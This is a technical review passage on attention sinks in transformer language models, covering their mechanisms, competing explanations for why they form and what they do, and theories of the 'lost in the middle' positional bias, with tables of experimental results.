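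Ran-Milo and colleagues disrupted each part on 300 texts of 40 tokens, drawn equally from film reviews, mathematics problems and code. They measured the average attention that tokens in the second half of each text paid to the first token:

| Intervention | Attention to first token | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 | 45% |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 | 3% |
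| Swap the MLP-processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 6% |
| Swap the unprocessed position signals at the same point | 0.557 | 99% |
| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 0.561 | 100% |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 | 50% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 18% |
| Zero the key weights in the three extreme dimensions | 0.367 | 65% |
| Zero the key weights in three random dimensions | 0.563 | 100% |

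If these tokens spread their attention evenly, the first token would receive 0.034. Swapping the processed position signals therefore removes the sink completely, and the two controls show that neither the word itself nor the unprocessed position signal sustains it. The evidence for the query bias is weaker because 0.251 is still seven times the even share, so other parts of the query must also favour the first token. The swap is much better evidence for the role of the first MLP than skipping every MLP, which disrupts the whole network.

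### Is there one mechanism?

Ran-Milo and colleagues argue that no single circuit explains all sinks, because models that lack one of GPT-2's three components still form sinks. Llama 2 has sinks but no query bias, and Gu and colleagues found sinks in models without any positional encoding. Sinks also form in models without MLPs. When Sun and colleagues replaced every MLP with more attention, the sink rate was 73.9%, compared with 46.0% for the standard design. The model without MLPs had smaller massive activations, which built up gradually over many layers.

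This is compatible with the table of interventions, since a trained GPT-2 depends on its query bias, but a model trained without one can develop a substitute. Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that a constant feature in the residual stream could replace the bias by acting through the query matrix. In both cases, an early MLP writes a few extreme values at the first position, and later queries align with the resulting key.

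Even this mechanism isn't universal. Sinks that form without massive activations don't follow it, Mistral's sink depends more on the BOS token than on position, and BERT has sinks without a causal mask. In all these cases, a key scores highly with many different queries, but that is close to the definition of a sink and doesn't explain how a model builds one.

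## Why does training produce sinks, and what are they for?

The usual explanation for why training favours sinks is that softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when no token is useful to it. Suppose three tokens each have a score of 0. Each gets a weight of 1/3, and the head adds the average of their value vectors to the residual stream, whether or not that helps. Adding a sink with a score of 4 changes this. Since e⁴ is about 54.6, the sink takes 54.6/57.6 = 0.948 of the attention and leaves 0.017 for each of the others. If the sink's value vector is zero and the others have length 1, the head's output can't be longer than 0.052. Clark and colleagues suggested that attention heads in BERT use this kind of "no-op".

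A sink can also reduce a head's output partially. With a score of 1.1, it would take half the attention and halve the output. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) treats this rescaling as the purpose of sinks, with the no-op as the extreme case.

A no-op requires a short value vector as well as a high score. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, put a limit on its length. If a head puts at least 1 − ε of its attention on the sink and its output is no longer than δ, then

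‖v_sink‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

where V is the length of the longest value vector. With ε = 0.052, δ = 0.05 and V = 1, the sink's value vector can't be longer than 0.11.

Some heads in trained models fit this description well. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to BOS otherwise. In their example sentence, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and BOS the shortest. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code but puts its attention on the first token on Wikipedia text.

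Guo and colleagues also reproduced the behaviour in a one-layer transformer. They generated strings in which each character depended only on the one before it, except after any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space). Each trigger was followed by a copy of the character before it. The MLP alone can predict what follows an ordinary character, so the model needs its attention head only at triggers. After training, the head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to BOS everywhere else.

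Guo and colleagues' analysis shows that BOS's high attention score and short value vector reinforce each other during training. As BOS receives more attention, its value vector disturbs the predictions more, so training shrinks the vector. A shorter vector makes BOS a better place for unused attention, so training raises its score. They observed the same pattern in the training of OLMo-7B, a full-size language model.

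### What changes the sink during training

The most detailed evidence on when sinks form comes from the small models that Gu and colleagues trained. In their standard run, on 5 billion tokens, the sink appeared early and ended at a rate of 18.18%. Lower learning rates delayed and weakened the sink, even when the models trained for more steps to compensate. Batch size had no effect. The sink disappeared when they used much less training data but the same number of steps, and they ruled out overfitting as the reason in a further check.

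Weight decay, which penalises large weights, had a strong effect:

| Weight decay | 0 | 0.1 (standard) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink rate | 15.20% | 18.18% | 41.08% | 37.71% | 6.13% | 0.01% |
| Validation loss | 3.72 | 3.73 | 3.80 | 3.90 | 4.23 | 5.24 |

Sinks form even without weight decay, so weight decay can't be their only cause. At the highest weight decay settings the model trains badly, which probably explains why the sink disappears there.

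Gu and colleagues also moved the sink by changing the training data. When they replaced the first token of every training sequence with a random one, the first-token sink rate rose to 27.03%. When they randomised the first two tokens, the sink moved to the second, with a rate of 14.08% against 1.98% for the first. Randomising only the second left the sink on the first. When they put the same fixed token in the second or third position of every sequence, the sink always formed on that token. Neither the random tokens nor the fixed ones help to predict the text that follows. The causal mask gives the first position an advantage, but these results show that the data can override it. It remains unclear why randomising the first two tokens moves the sink to the second.

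Their most informative experiment gave each head an alternative to the first token: a learned key that belonged to no token, with a value vector fixed at zero. The first-token sink rate fell from 18.18% to 0.00%, while 73.34% of heads put more than 0.3 of their attention on the new key. Validation loss was practically unchanged at 3.72. Adding a learned value vector without a key barely changed the sink rate (17.53%). When they gave the new key a long fixed value vector instead of zero, attention returned to the first token. Heads therefore learn to use a key that attracts attention without adding anything to the output, and the first token is just a convenient place for one.

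If sinks arise because attention weights must sum to one, removing that constraint should prevent them. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 regardless of the others. The sink rate, computed after rescaling the weights to sum to one, was 0.44%. When they kept the sigmoid but divided the weights by their sum during training, the rate was 30.24%, so the normalisation matters rather than the exponential function. In models with 1 billion parameters, sigmoid attention without normalisation reduced the rate from 45.11% to 2.46%, though validation loss was slightly higher (3.10 against 3.07). Several newer architectures rely on the same principle.

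### When a sink is the only solution

These experiments don't show whether some tasks require sinks or training merely tends to produce them. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that one kind of task does require them. In this task, each sequence consists of BOS, one trigger token at a random position, and ordinary tokens with random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except BOS, and at every other position it must output zero.

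The theorem concerns a single softmax attention head. For any small ε and δ, there is an error level η such that, in every model whose worst error is at most η, with probability at least 1 − δ every non-trigger position puts at least 1 − ε of its attention on BOS. As the error approaches zero, the share of attention these positions put on the sink must therefore approach 1.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an almost perfect model puts a fixed share of its attention on ordinary tokens at a position where it must output zero. Ran-Milo shows that those tokens can't reliably cancel one another out, so the model must map many of them to value vectors near zero. Two of these tokens, z and z′, differ clearly in content. When each appears between BOS and a trigger, the correct outputs differ by (z − z′)/2, but the model has erased the information needed to tell the two cases apart, so it can't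 be almost perfect.

Softmax is essential to the result. Ran-Milo constructed a head that replaces softmax weights with max(0, score) divided by the number of tokens so far. This head can set all its weights to zero, so it solves the task exactly with no attention on BOS. In experiments on 16-token sequences, softmax models put nearly all their attention on BOS at non-trigger positions, while models with the alternative weights put almost none there.

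The theorem's model has no MLP and no residual stream, and its inputs explicitly mark BOS and the trigger. For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proved only that at least one layer has a near-total sink at one or more non-trigger positions. In a four-layer network with four heads per layer, one head put almost no attention on BOS while others formed strong sinks. The proof also assumes that the correct default output is zero. It doesn't show that predicting text requires heads that output zero by default, although the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B looks like one.

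Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, object to another assumption. The proof moves a pair of tokens from anywhere in a sequence to positions 2 and 3, which works only if that pair can occur there. They replace this assumption with geometric conditions. For example, it is enough that all token vectors lie on the same side of some plane through the origin and that the head's outputs span as many dimensions as its inputs. The first condition keeps the vectors from cancelling out when the head averages them. Under the second, the head can't erase any part of an ordinary token's content, since later tokens may need it. If BOS has a zero value vector, the head can then output exactly zero only by attending to BOS. Súkeník and colleagues report that both conditions hold in pretrained models.

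They also question whether a head needs to output zero at all. If every token attends only to itself, the weights form a diagonal line in the attention map and no information moves between tokens, but the head still adds something to each token, much as an MLP would. In GPT-2 medium, 6% of heads have at least 40% of their attention on the diagonal, compared with 9.5% in Gemma 7B and 0.6% in Llama 3.1 8B.

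Sinks may be more common than diagonal patterns, in which every token attends to itself, because they need smaller weights. To make every token attend to BOS, the product of the query and key matrices needs only one dominant direction. To produce a diagonal pattern, it has to distinguish all the tokens from one another. For n token vectors of length 1 at right angles, Súkeník and colleagues calculate a weight size of κ√n for a sink and κn for a diagonal pattern, where κ sets how sharp the attention is. With 64 tokens, these are 8κ and 64κ. Weight decay penalises exactly this measure of size, which fits the rise in Gu and colleagues' sink rate from 15.20% to 41.08% under stronger weight decay. The diagonal pattern can need smaller weights overall when its extra update is useful to the model, because a model with a sink then has to produce that update in its MLP.

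### Sinks as protection against over-mixing

Sinks and diagonals both keep tokens from exchanging information, and Barbero and colleagues argue that this is the purpose of sinks. Attention replaces each token's vector with a blend of others, and many layers of blending can make the vectors hard to tell apart. Barbero and colleagues call this over-mixing and expect it to get worse with more layers and longer texts.

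To measure mixing, they ask how much a small change in token i's initial vector can alter token j's vector after L layers. This quantity is the norm of a Jacobian, the matrix of all the partial derivatives, and they prove an upper limit on it:

‖∂v_j^(L) / ∂v_i^(0)‖ ≤ C^L Σ_paths ā^(1) ā^(2) ⋯ ā^(L)

The sum runs over every route from i to j through the layers. For each step on a route, ā is the attention weight between the two tokens, summed over all heads, plus a contribution from the residual stream when the route stays at the same token. C is an upper bound on how much any layer can amplify a change. The sum is close to the cumulative influence that attention rollout estimates.

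A sink lowers this limit, as a small case with one head and two layers shows. The input is BOS followed by tokens a and b, C is 1, and the residual stream counts as 1. If attention is even, the routes from a to b add up to 0.94. If a and b each put 0.9 of their attention on BOS and split the rest evenly among the tokens after it, the total is 0.11. Changes to BOS could still spread widely, but BOS is the same in every text.

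The derivation treats attention weights as fixed when the input changes, and it leaves out normalisation. It also gives only an upper limit on sensitivity, which can fall without the actual sensitivity falling. Barbero and colleagues therefore tested the idea on Gemma 7B. They changed "greatest writer" to "best writer" in a paragraph about Shakespeare and recorded how far the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. The change spread much further when they left out BOS.

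This test has a serious confound, because Gemma works badly without BOS. When Barbero and colleagues trained a 120-million-parameter model with BOS always in first position, removing BOS afterwards reduced the sink rate from 90.84% to 0.05% and raised validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The spread of the change in Gemma may therefore reflect a malfunctioning model as much as the loss of a protective mechanism.

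The evidence on text length comes from models of the same size, each trained on 5 billion tokens, with contexts of 128 to 2,048 tokens. Sinks hardly formed at 128 tokens and became more common as the context grew, while validation losses stayed comparable. The over-mixing account predicts this, but so does the simple softmax account. A sink with a score of 4 gets 0.948 of the attention when there are three other tokens with a score of 0, but only 0.026 when there are 2,047. To get 0.948 again, it would need a score of about 10.5. Long contexts therefore push a model towards stronger sinks even if each head only needs a way to do nothing.

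For depth, Barbero and colleagues compared the three sizes of Llama 3.1, counting heads whose average attention to BOS exceeded 0.8:

| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.29% |

The 78.29% for the 405B model is the share of heads that give BOS more than 80% of their attention, although their introduction describes it as almost 80% of the attention. It implies only that BOS receives between 63% (0.7829 × 0.8) and 96% of the attention on average. The trend supports their prediction, but these models differ in width as well as depth. Among the model families that Gu and colleagues measured with a threshold of 0.3, sinks grew clearly with size only in Pythia. The Llama 3 models were already close to 100% on that measure, so it couldn't have revealed a trend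 in them.

Súkeník and colleagues tested whether denser attention makes tokens more alike. In theory, the value and output matrices can push the token vectors apart again, but they rarely do so enough to offset the mixing. About half of the heads met a condition under which denser attention must increase similarity, and few met the opposite condition. Replacing the attention in Llama 3 8B with perfectly even attention made the token vectors considerably more similar. Over-mixing is therefore a real risk, but it can't by itself explain why models use sinks, because a diagonal pattern would also prevent it.

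### Sinks that pass on information

A no-op requires a value vector close to zero, and some sinks don't have one. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that such sinks mark groups of tokens. A sink "catches" the attention of the tokens after it, "tags" them by adding the same vector to each, and "releases" them into the residual stream, where later layers can use the tag to find them.

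They illustrate this with a two-layer model that averages the numbers after a separator. A number x enters as the pair (x, −1) and the separator as (0, −s), with s very large. The dot product between the separator and any number is s, so every later number attends almost entirely to the separator, and the head adds s to the second entry of that number's pair. In the next layer, the last token attends only to tokens with a large second entry and averages their first entries. The theorem shows only that one particular choice of weights works, although the abstract describes this as proof that averaging makes the mechanism necessary.

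In Phi-3 Medium, Zhang and colleagues found a head in layer 3 with two sinks. Its outputs fell into two groups according to which sink each token attended to, and a similar grouping was still visible in layer 17. They also removed half of the model's weights with three pruning methods, of which only OATS preserved the sinks. The model pruned with OATS gained more from worked examples on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, than the other two did, and the gap widened as the number of examples rose from zero to five. The methods differ in more than their effect on sinks, so this is weak evidence that tags help a model learn from examples. A later version of the paper, *Attention Sinks*, adds that a classifier can extract information from the tags, such as whether a statement is true.

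Zhang and colleagues suggest that the no-op account still describes the sink on the first token, and that tagging describes sinks on later tokens, whose positions depend on the text. Two sinks in one head would be redundant if both were only places for unused attention.

Fesser and colleagues found both functions in one vision transformer, DINOv2-Giant. Most sinks in its early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. In deeper layers, many sinks had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every patch. Setting the value vectors to zero made little difference for the first group but changed the final patch vectors for the second. Giving a sink from the first group an ordinary value vector was disruptive, as the no-op account predicts. Attention maps alone would not have distinguished the two groups.

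### Sinks and compressed middle layers

Another account links sinks to a change in the middle layers as a whole. At each layer, the vectors of all tokens in a text form the rows of a matrix, and each principal direction of that matrix accounts for a share of its total squared length. The entropy of these shares is low when a few directions dominate. In many language models, this entropy falls sharply in the middle layers and recovers near the final layer, a pattern called a compression valley.

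Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, trace both the valley and the sink to the massive activation on BOS. If M is the squared length of the BOS vector and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, they prove that the share of the main direction is at least

(M + αR) / (M + R)

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors align with BOS. If BOS has length 100 and 63 other tokens have length 1, the share is at least 99.4% even when α is zero.

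Across six models, entropy fell in the same layers where the BOS vector grew, with a correlation of −0.9 between the two changes. The correlation between the BOS vector's length and the sink rate was weaker, at 0.58. In Llama 3 8B, deleting what the first layer's MLP adds to BOS kept entropy near 0.5 instead of letting it drop to 0.02, and reduced the sink rate from its normal 85% to 100% to zero throughout the network.

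They conclude that models work in three phases, mixing information between tokens in roughly the first 20% of layers, compressing it without further mixing from there to about 85% of the depth, and then refining individual predictions. Simple classifiers trained on each layer's vectors do best at 25% to 75% of the depth, while next-token prediction keeps improving until the last layer.

The theorem doesn't support the full interpretation, because a single enormous vector is enough to produce low entropy, whatever happens to the other tokens. The valley therefore doesn't show that the model compresses the content of the text, and the classifier results only coincide with the valley. Some sinks also form without massive activations, so the link to sinks isn't strict. Yang and Song found that the distribution of variation over directions changes two to three layers before a sink forms, but they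 caution that this change doesn't fully determine the sink.

### Function or by-product?

If removing a sink harms a trained model, the model relies on that sink, but the sink may not have been worth learning. Barbero and colleagues' model trained with a fixed BOS failed without it, while a model trained without BOS reached a loss of 2.70, practically the same as the first model's 2.69 with BOS. To tell whether a sink has a function or is a by-product, an experiment has to change what is available during training.

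If sinks serve as no-ops, models should stop forming them once heads have another way to do nothing, and should perform equally well. Gu and colleagues' added key and sigmoid attention both gave this result. If sinks are a by-product, suppressing them should do no harm even without a substitute. Sun and colleagues (2026) report that changes to a model's design can suppress sinks without harming language modelling. They attribute sinks mainly to head size and the lengths of the training texts, but they also find that sinks bias some heads towards nearby words, and they don't conclude that sinks are useless. Suppression without loss is evidence against a function only if the altered heads have no other way to reduce their output.

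A by-product explanation also needs a reason why training would concentrate attention for no benefit. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) proposes that gradient descent itself pushes softmax to put most of its weight on a few options. This could explain why attention becomes concentrated, but not why it settles on a token whose value vector is close to zero. It also doesn't explain why a head would be dormant on Wikipedia and active on code, a pattern the no-op account predicts.

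The over-mixing account also predicts that models with fewer sinks should perform worse unless something else limits mixing. Barbero and colleagues' data give this prediction little support. They trained models whose tokens could attend only within their own document. The sink rate was 28.23% without BOS and 90.56% with BOS fixed in first position, but validation loss was 2.67 in both cases. At least at this size, a model can do without most of its strong sinks. Larger and deeper models would provide a better test, because over-mixing should be worse in them.

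Individual sink heads also differ in importance. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that BOS can be essential to a model even though many heads that attend to it are expendable. A head that is dormant on most texts would fit that description. But *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that, in models that process several kinds of input, removing heads with similarly strong sinks improved performance in some cases and clearly reduced it in others. A high sink score alone therefore does not show that a head does nothing.

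Ran-Milo's theorem suggests that if designers penalise attention to BOS but keep softmax, the model should either get worse at tasks that need a no-op or build a sink somewhere else. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports a similar shift in trained models that process images and text. When the researchers removed a sink on an image patch, its attention went to the sink in the text and the answers hardly changed. Softmax alone could produce this shift, because removing one token increases all the other weights by the same factor, so the largest weight gains the most. Testing whether training rebuilds the sink would require training a model under the penalty.

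## Why do transformers favour the start and end of a text?

Language models tend to use information at the start and end of a long text better than information in the middle, a pattern researchers call "lost in the middle". One explanation is that the pattern comes from the causal mask and the residual stream, which exist before training. Another is that it comes from what the training data require a model to recall. Attention sinks don't explain the pattern by themselves, because many add almost nothing to the output.

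### More routes from early tokens

The causal mask gives early tokens more routes to the output. With four tokens, two layers of even attention and no residual stream, the first token can reach the fourth through any of the four positions. These routes have weights of 1/4 × 1, 1/4 × 1/2, 1/4 × 1/3 and 1/4 × 1/4, so the first token's total influence is 0.521. The second token has three routes and a total influence of 0.271, and the third has two routes and a total of 0.146. The fourth has only the route through its own position, which has a weight of 0.063.

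More layers widen the gap. With 24 layers, the first of four tokens has 2,600 routes to the last token, which still has only one route to itself.

Wu and colleagues prove that the first token eventually takes over completely. Their Theorem 4.1 covers networks that consist only of causal attention, with one head per layer and no MLPs, residual stream or positional encoding. It assumes that the query and key matrices stay below a fixed size in every layer, and that the product of the value matrices also stays bounded, however many layers there are. If P_t(j→i) is token j's share of the cumulative influence on token i at layer t, then

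P_t(1→i) → 1 as t → ∞, and P_t(j→i) ≤ C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t for every j > 1

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1.

The proof assumes bounded matrices, which give bounded scores, so softmax gives every visible token a weight of at least ε. In each layer, a token at position j or later therefore gives at least (j − 1)ε of its weight to the tokens before j. The mask prevents those earlier tokens from giving any weight to tokens at j or later, so the later tokens' cumulative share of the weight shrinks by at least that fraction per layer.

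Influence also converges on the first token when each token can attend only to a window of recent tokens, because the first token's influence travels through the tokens in between. Smaller windows slow this convergence. If the first K tokens can all attend to one another, as in models with a prefix mask, influence converges on those K tokens as a group.

The theorem's prediction is false for real models. A model whose output depended only on the first token couldn't answer a question at the end of a prompt. The error comes from leaving out the residual stream.

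### What the residual stream preserves

If the residual stream and attention each have a weight of 1/2 in the four-token example, the influences become 0.255, 0.193, 0.161 and 0.391. The profile is now U-shaped because the last token has a route that skips both attention steps, which adds 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25 to its influence.

Chowdhury derives a general formula for even attention over L tokens and H layers, in which attention has a share α of each layer's output and the residual stream has the rest. An equivalent short form gives the influence of token j on the last token as

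C(L−1, j−1) Σ_{m=j..L} (−1)^(m−j) C(L−j, m−j) (1 − α + α/m)^H

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. Setting α to 1 removes the residual stream. For four tokens, the formula gives these influences:

| Layers | Attention's share α | First token | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |
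| 24 | 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 24 | 0.05 | 0.296 | 0.173 | 0.131 | 0.400 |

If attention and the residual stream contribute equally at each layer, the residual stream only delays the collapse, and the first token has 99.7% of the influence after 24 layers. If attention contributes 5% per layer, 24 layers produce almost the same U shape as two layers at 50%, because attention's shares add up to similar totals (1.2 and 1).

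Herasimchyk and colleagues prove a general version of this for infinitely deep networks, where attention's share can differ from layer to layer and the matrices are still assumed to be bounded. Every token keeps some influence on its own final vector if the shares add up to a finite number, but all influence collapses onto the first token if the sum is infinite. Any fixed share, however small, therefore leads to collapse at sufficient depth. The theorem doesn't settle what happens in real networks, which have finite depth, but it suggests that the residual stream protects late tokens only if attention adds little to it in each layer.

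Chowdhury describes the middle of a text as a dead zone with an influence of order 1/(H − 1)!. This figure comes from his formula for attention without a residual stream. On a long text rescaled to length 1, the influence density at point x is then

(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H − 1)!

For 24 layers, the factorial formula gives a density of about 10⁻²⁶ halfway through the text. The same author's theory gives about 10⁻⁴ with an even residual mix, 22 orders of magnitude higher. The factorial formula therefore greatly exaggerates how weak the middle is in a network with a residual stream.

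He also calls the U shape inevitable, but this holds only for particular attention patterns. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token counterexample in which the third token puts 98% of its attention on the second, and the second puts 99% on itself. In a version of their model with a total attention share of 2, the middle token has 84% of the influence. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating the layers as a continuous flow. In its analysis, the mask can amplify early positions and the residual stream can preserve an existing preference for the end, but neither forces a U shape.

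### Influence before and after training

Chowdhury measured a U-shaped profile in an untrained Qwen2-0.5B, and it had a rank correlation of 0.99 with his formula. Removing RoPE hardly changed the profile (the rank correlation between the two versions was also 0.99). An untrained model's query and key weights are random, so its queries and keys have no preferred direction, and rotating them, as RoPE does, doesn't change the distribution of their scores. Untrained GPT-2 models, which use learned position vectors instead of RoPE, also had U-shaped profiles.

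These results show that a U shape can exist without RoPE before training, but not that RoPE is unimportant after training, when queries and keys have preferred directions. Chowdhury nevertheless writes that efforts to flatten positional encodings are based on a misunderstanding of the network's geometry, although he says elsewhere that he doesn't consider such changes useless.

He then measured the pretrained version of the same model on 200 texts from Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset. The U shape was still there but deeper, with the ratio between the highest and lowest influence rising from about 100 before training to about 1,000 after it. When he joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without any separator, the trained model's influence curve had sharp spikes at the joins, while the untrained model's curve stayed smooth. Training had therefore added sensitivity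 to changes of content to the broad U shape.

Chowdhury also trained a new model for 100 steps. Spikes appeared within about 50 steps, and the valley became deeper relative to the end of the text. Each step used one sequence from a pool of only 50 documents, so the run is weak evidence about full pretraining. He argues that training can't easily fill the valley because the middle positions also receive the smallest gradients. But the same weights process every position, so what a model learns from the ends of a text can also help it in the middle.

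The comparison with the pretrained model is better evidence that a valley remains after ordinary training. It still doesn't identify the cause, because the training data could cause a bias towards both ends independently of the architecture.

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their theory with ten trained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. For each layer, they estimated attention's share from the lengths of three vectors:

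λ = (‖after‖ + ‖attention‖ − ‖before‖) / (2‖after‖)

Here "before" and "after" refer to the residual stream on either side of the attention step. If attention adds a vector of length 2 to a stream of length 10 in the same direction, attention's share is 2/12. They used these shares to predict each position's influence. They then measured how strongly the probability of the model's predicted next token responded to each input vector, and compared the two profiles. The distance between the profiles is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the text's length.

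Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, with texts of 256 tokens, the mean distance was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 for an even split and 0.09 for the measured shares. When influence was measured by blanking out one token at a time instead of using gradients, the mean distance for the measured shares was 0.10. The two measures of influence differed from each other by 0.06, so the theory's error isn't much larger than the uncertainty in the influence it predicts.

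The advantage over an even split was less consistent on texts of 2,048 tokens. It was large for Qwen3-8B (0.04 against 0.60) but negligible for BLOOM-7B1 (0.14 against 0.15).

They also tested whether the theory predicts what happens when attention is made weaker or stronger. In six models, they multiplied the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 and measured the influence of the first and last 26 positions. According to the theory, weaker attention should shift influence from the start to the end, and stronger attention should do the opposite. All 24 changes went in the predicted direction, although four were too small to distinguish from zero. The theory often overestimated the size of the changes. In MPT-7B, it predicted that weaker attention would raise the last positions' share of influence by 8.9 percentage points, but the measured rise was 1.6.

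How much of this is due to architecture depends on the positional encoding. For the ALiBi models, the prediction uses only the mask, the fixed distance penalties and the measured attention shares, not the content of the text. Its distance of 0.03 for Falcon-RW-7B is good evidence that these three inputs are enough to describe that model's profile. For the RoPE models, the prediction also uses the trained attention weights and value vectors, averaged over many texts. In both cases the attention shares come from trained models, so the fit shows how the parts of a trained model combine, but not why training produced those parts.

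### Recency beyond the last token

Combining a residual stream with even attention doesn't quite produce the pattern seen in trained models. In the second row of the table, influence is lowest at the third token, just before the last. Herasimchyk and colleagues show that with even attention, influence typically falls until the second-last token and rises only at the last. In the pretrained Qwen2 model, by contrast, influence is higher across the final 10–15% of the text. Something within attention must therefore also favour nearby tokens.

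Positional encoding is one candidate. ALiBi multiplies a token's weight by e^(−m) for each step of distance, before softmax rescales the weights. With m = 0.223, this factor is 0.8. Wu and colleagues combine this decay with the growing number of routes and find that, without a residual stream, influence after H layers peaks at a distance of about

(H − 1) / (e^m − 1)

When m = 0.223, the peak is 4 tokens back with two layers and 20 tokens back with six, so adding layers counteracts the preference for recent tokens.

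They tested this on small networks that received eight items, each followed by a label, and then had to give the label of a repeated item. The training data favoured no position. To measure a trained network's preference, they put the same item at two positions and counted only one position's label as correct. With ALiBi's decay and two layers, accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher when the last item's label was correct than when the first item's was. With six layers, it was 1.4 points higher for the first item. This fits the formula, because 20 tokens back is before the start of their 17-token sequences.

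RoPE's decay is much weaker in their analysis. They assume that the model relies on the slowest-turning pair of entries and queries and keys point in similar directions before the rotation. The weight at distance x then falls roughly as exp(−cx²θ²), where θ is around 1/10,000 per token. If c is 1, a token 1,000 positions away still has 99% of its original weight. Faster-turning pairs are more sensitive to distance, but their contributions oscillate, so this analysis can't explain a strong preference for nearby text.

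When Wu and colleagues added a residual stream to their RoPE networks, the first item's advantage over the last did not grow steadily with depth. It was 39 points with two layers, 44 with six and 2 with ten. At ten layers, the first and last items had advantages of 18 and 15 points over the middle one, so accuracy was U-shaped even though the training data had no positional bias.

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders*, identify another source of recency bias. They analyse a transformer without learned weights or positional encoding. After the first layer, each token's vector mixes its own original vector with those of earlier tokens. A later key has more of these original vectors in common with the current query, which raises its score, but mixing more vectors also shortens the key vector, which lowers the score. Without normalisation,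 the two effects cancel, and all earlier keys get the same score. LayerNorm rescales the keys to the same length, so nearer keys score higher in the second layer.

The effect is small in wide vectors. Kim and colleagues simulated sequences of ten tokens and counted how often the nearer of two keys had the higher score, where 50% means no preference:

| Token vectors | 16 dimensions | 64 dimensions |
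|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50.15% | 50.00% |
| With a shared component | 63.8% | 55.4% |
| With a shared component and a residual stream | 59.3% | 54.6% |

Token vectors in trained models share a component, so the lower two rows are more realistic. But the analysis leaves out learned weights and RoPE, either of which could outweigh a preference this weak. The result is compatible with that of Wu and colleagues, though Kim and colleagues present it as resolving a conflict between them. Scores in one layer can favour nearby tokens while cumulative influence over many layers favours the first.

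### What the training data reward

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, propose that the U shape is an adaptation to the demands of training, where some tasks require information from anywhere in a text and others mostly require recent information. To separate these demands, they used tasks from research on human memory, in which people also remember the first and last items of a list best.

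They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B from random weights on 100,000 lists of 64 nouns. In free recall, the model had to output the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. In running span, it had to output only the last n items, with n drawn at random from 1 to 7. The last item was therefore always needed, but the seventh from the end only when n was 7. A third group of models learned both tasks together.

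| Training task | GPT-2 models | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | Near-perfect accuracy; recall starts at the beginning | Near-perfect accuracy; recall starts at the beginning |
| Running span | Better recall of items nearer the end | Better recall of items nearer the end |
| Both | U-shaped accuracy in free recall | Near-perfect accuracy; recall starts at either end |

The recency result follows directly from the task. Primacy is harder to explain, because free recall doesn't reward early items more than others. Accuracy was also near-perfect throughout the list, so primacy appeared only in where in the list the models began their answers.

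Salvatore and colleagues therefore trained two other architectures on free recall. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, recalled the beginning best and usually started there. T5, a transformer whose encoder has no causal mask and so lets every item attend to every other, started anywhere in the list with about equal probability. The researchers attribute primacy to autoregressive processing, in which each step depends only on earlier ones. But T5 also generates its answers one token at a time, so primacy more likely comes from how a model reads the list.

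The researchers also disrupted every attention layer with a head that gave the first token an average weight above 0.8. Free recall got worse throughout the list, especially at the first item. Performance on running span didn't change significantly, and the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks lost their U-shaped recall curve. Disrupting whole layers removes more than the attention sinks, but in a further check, disrupting attention to other positions harmed recall only near those positions. This suggests that the first token has a special role in recalling the whole list.

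A second task was closer to ordinary next-token prediction. The models received a list of 64 symbols followed by a short excerpt from it, and had to continue the excerpt. Accuracy was near its ceiling whether the excerpts came from anywhere in the list or mostly from the end. Training on both kinds together again produced a U shape, which was strong in the GPT-2 models and slight in Llama.

The results of Salvatore and colleagues don't support their claim that the U shape is an optimal adaptation. In free recall, the middle items count as much as the others, so a dip in the middle lowers the model's accuracy. Llama learned the same pair of noun tasks without a dip. The U shape in GPT-2 looks more like a compromise between two tasks in models that didn't fully master both.

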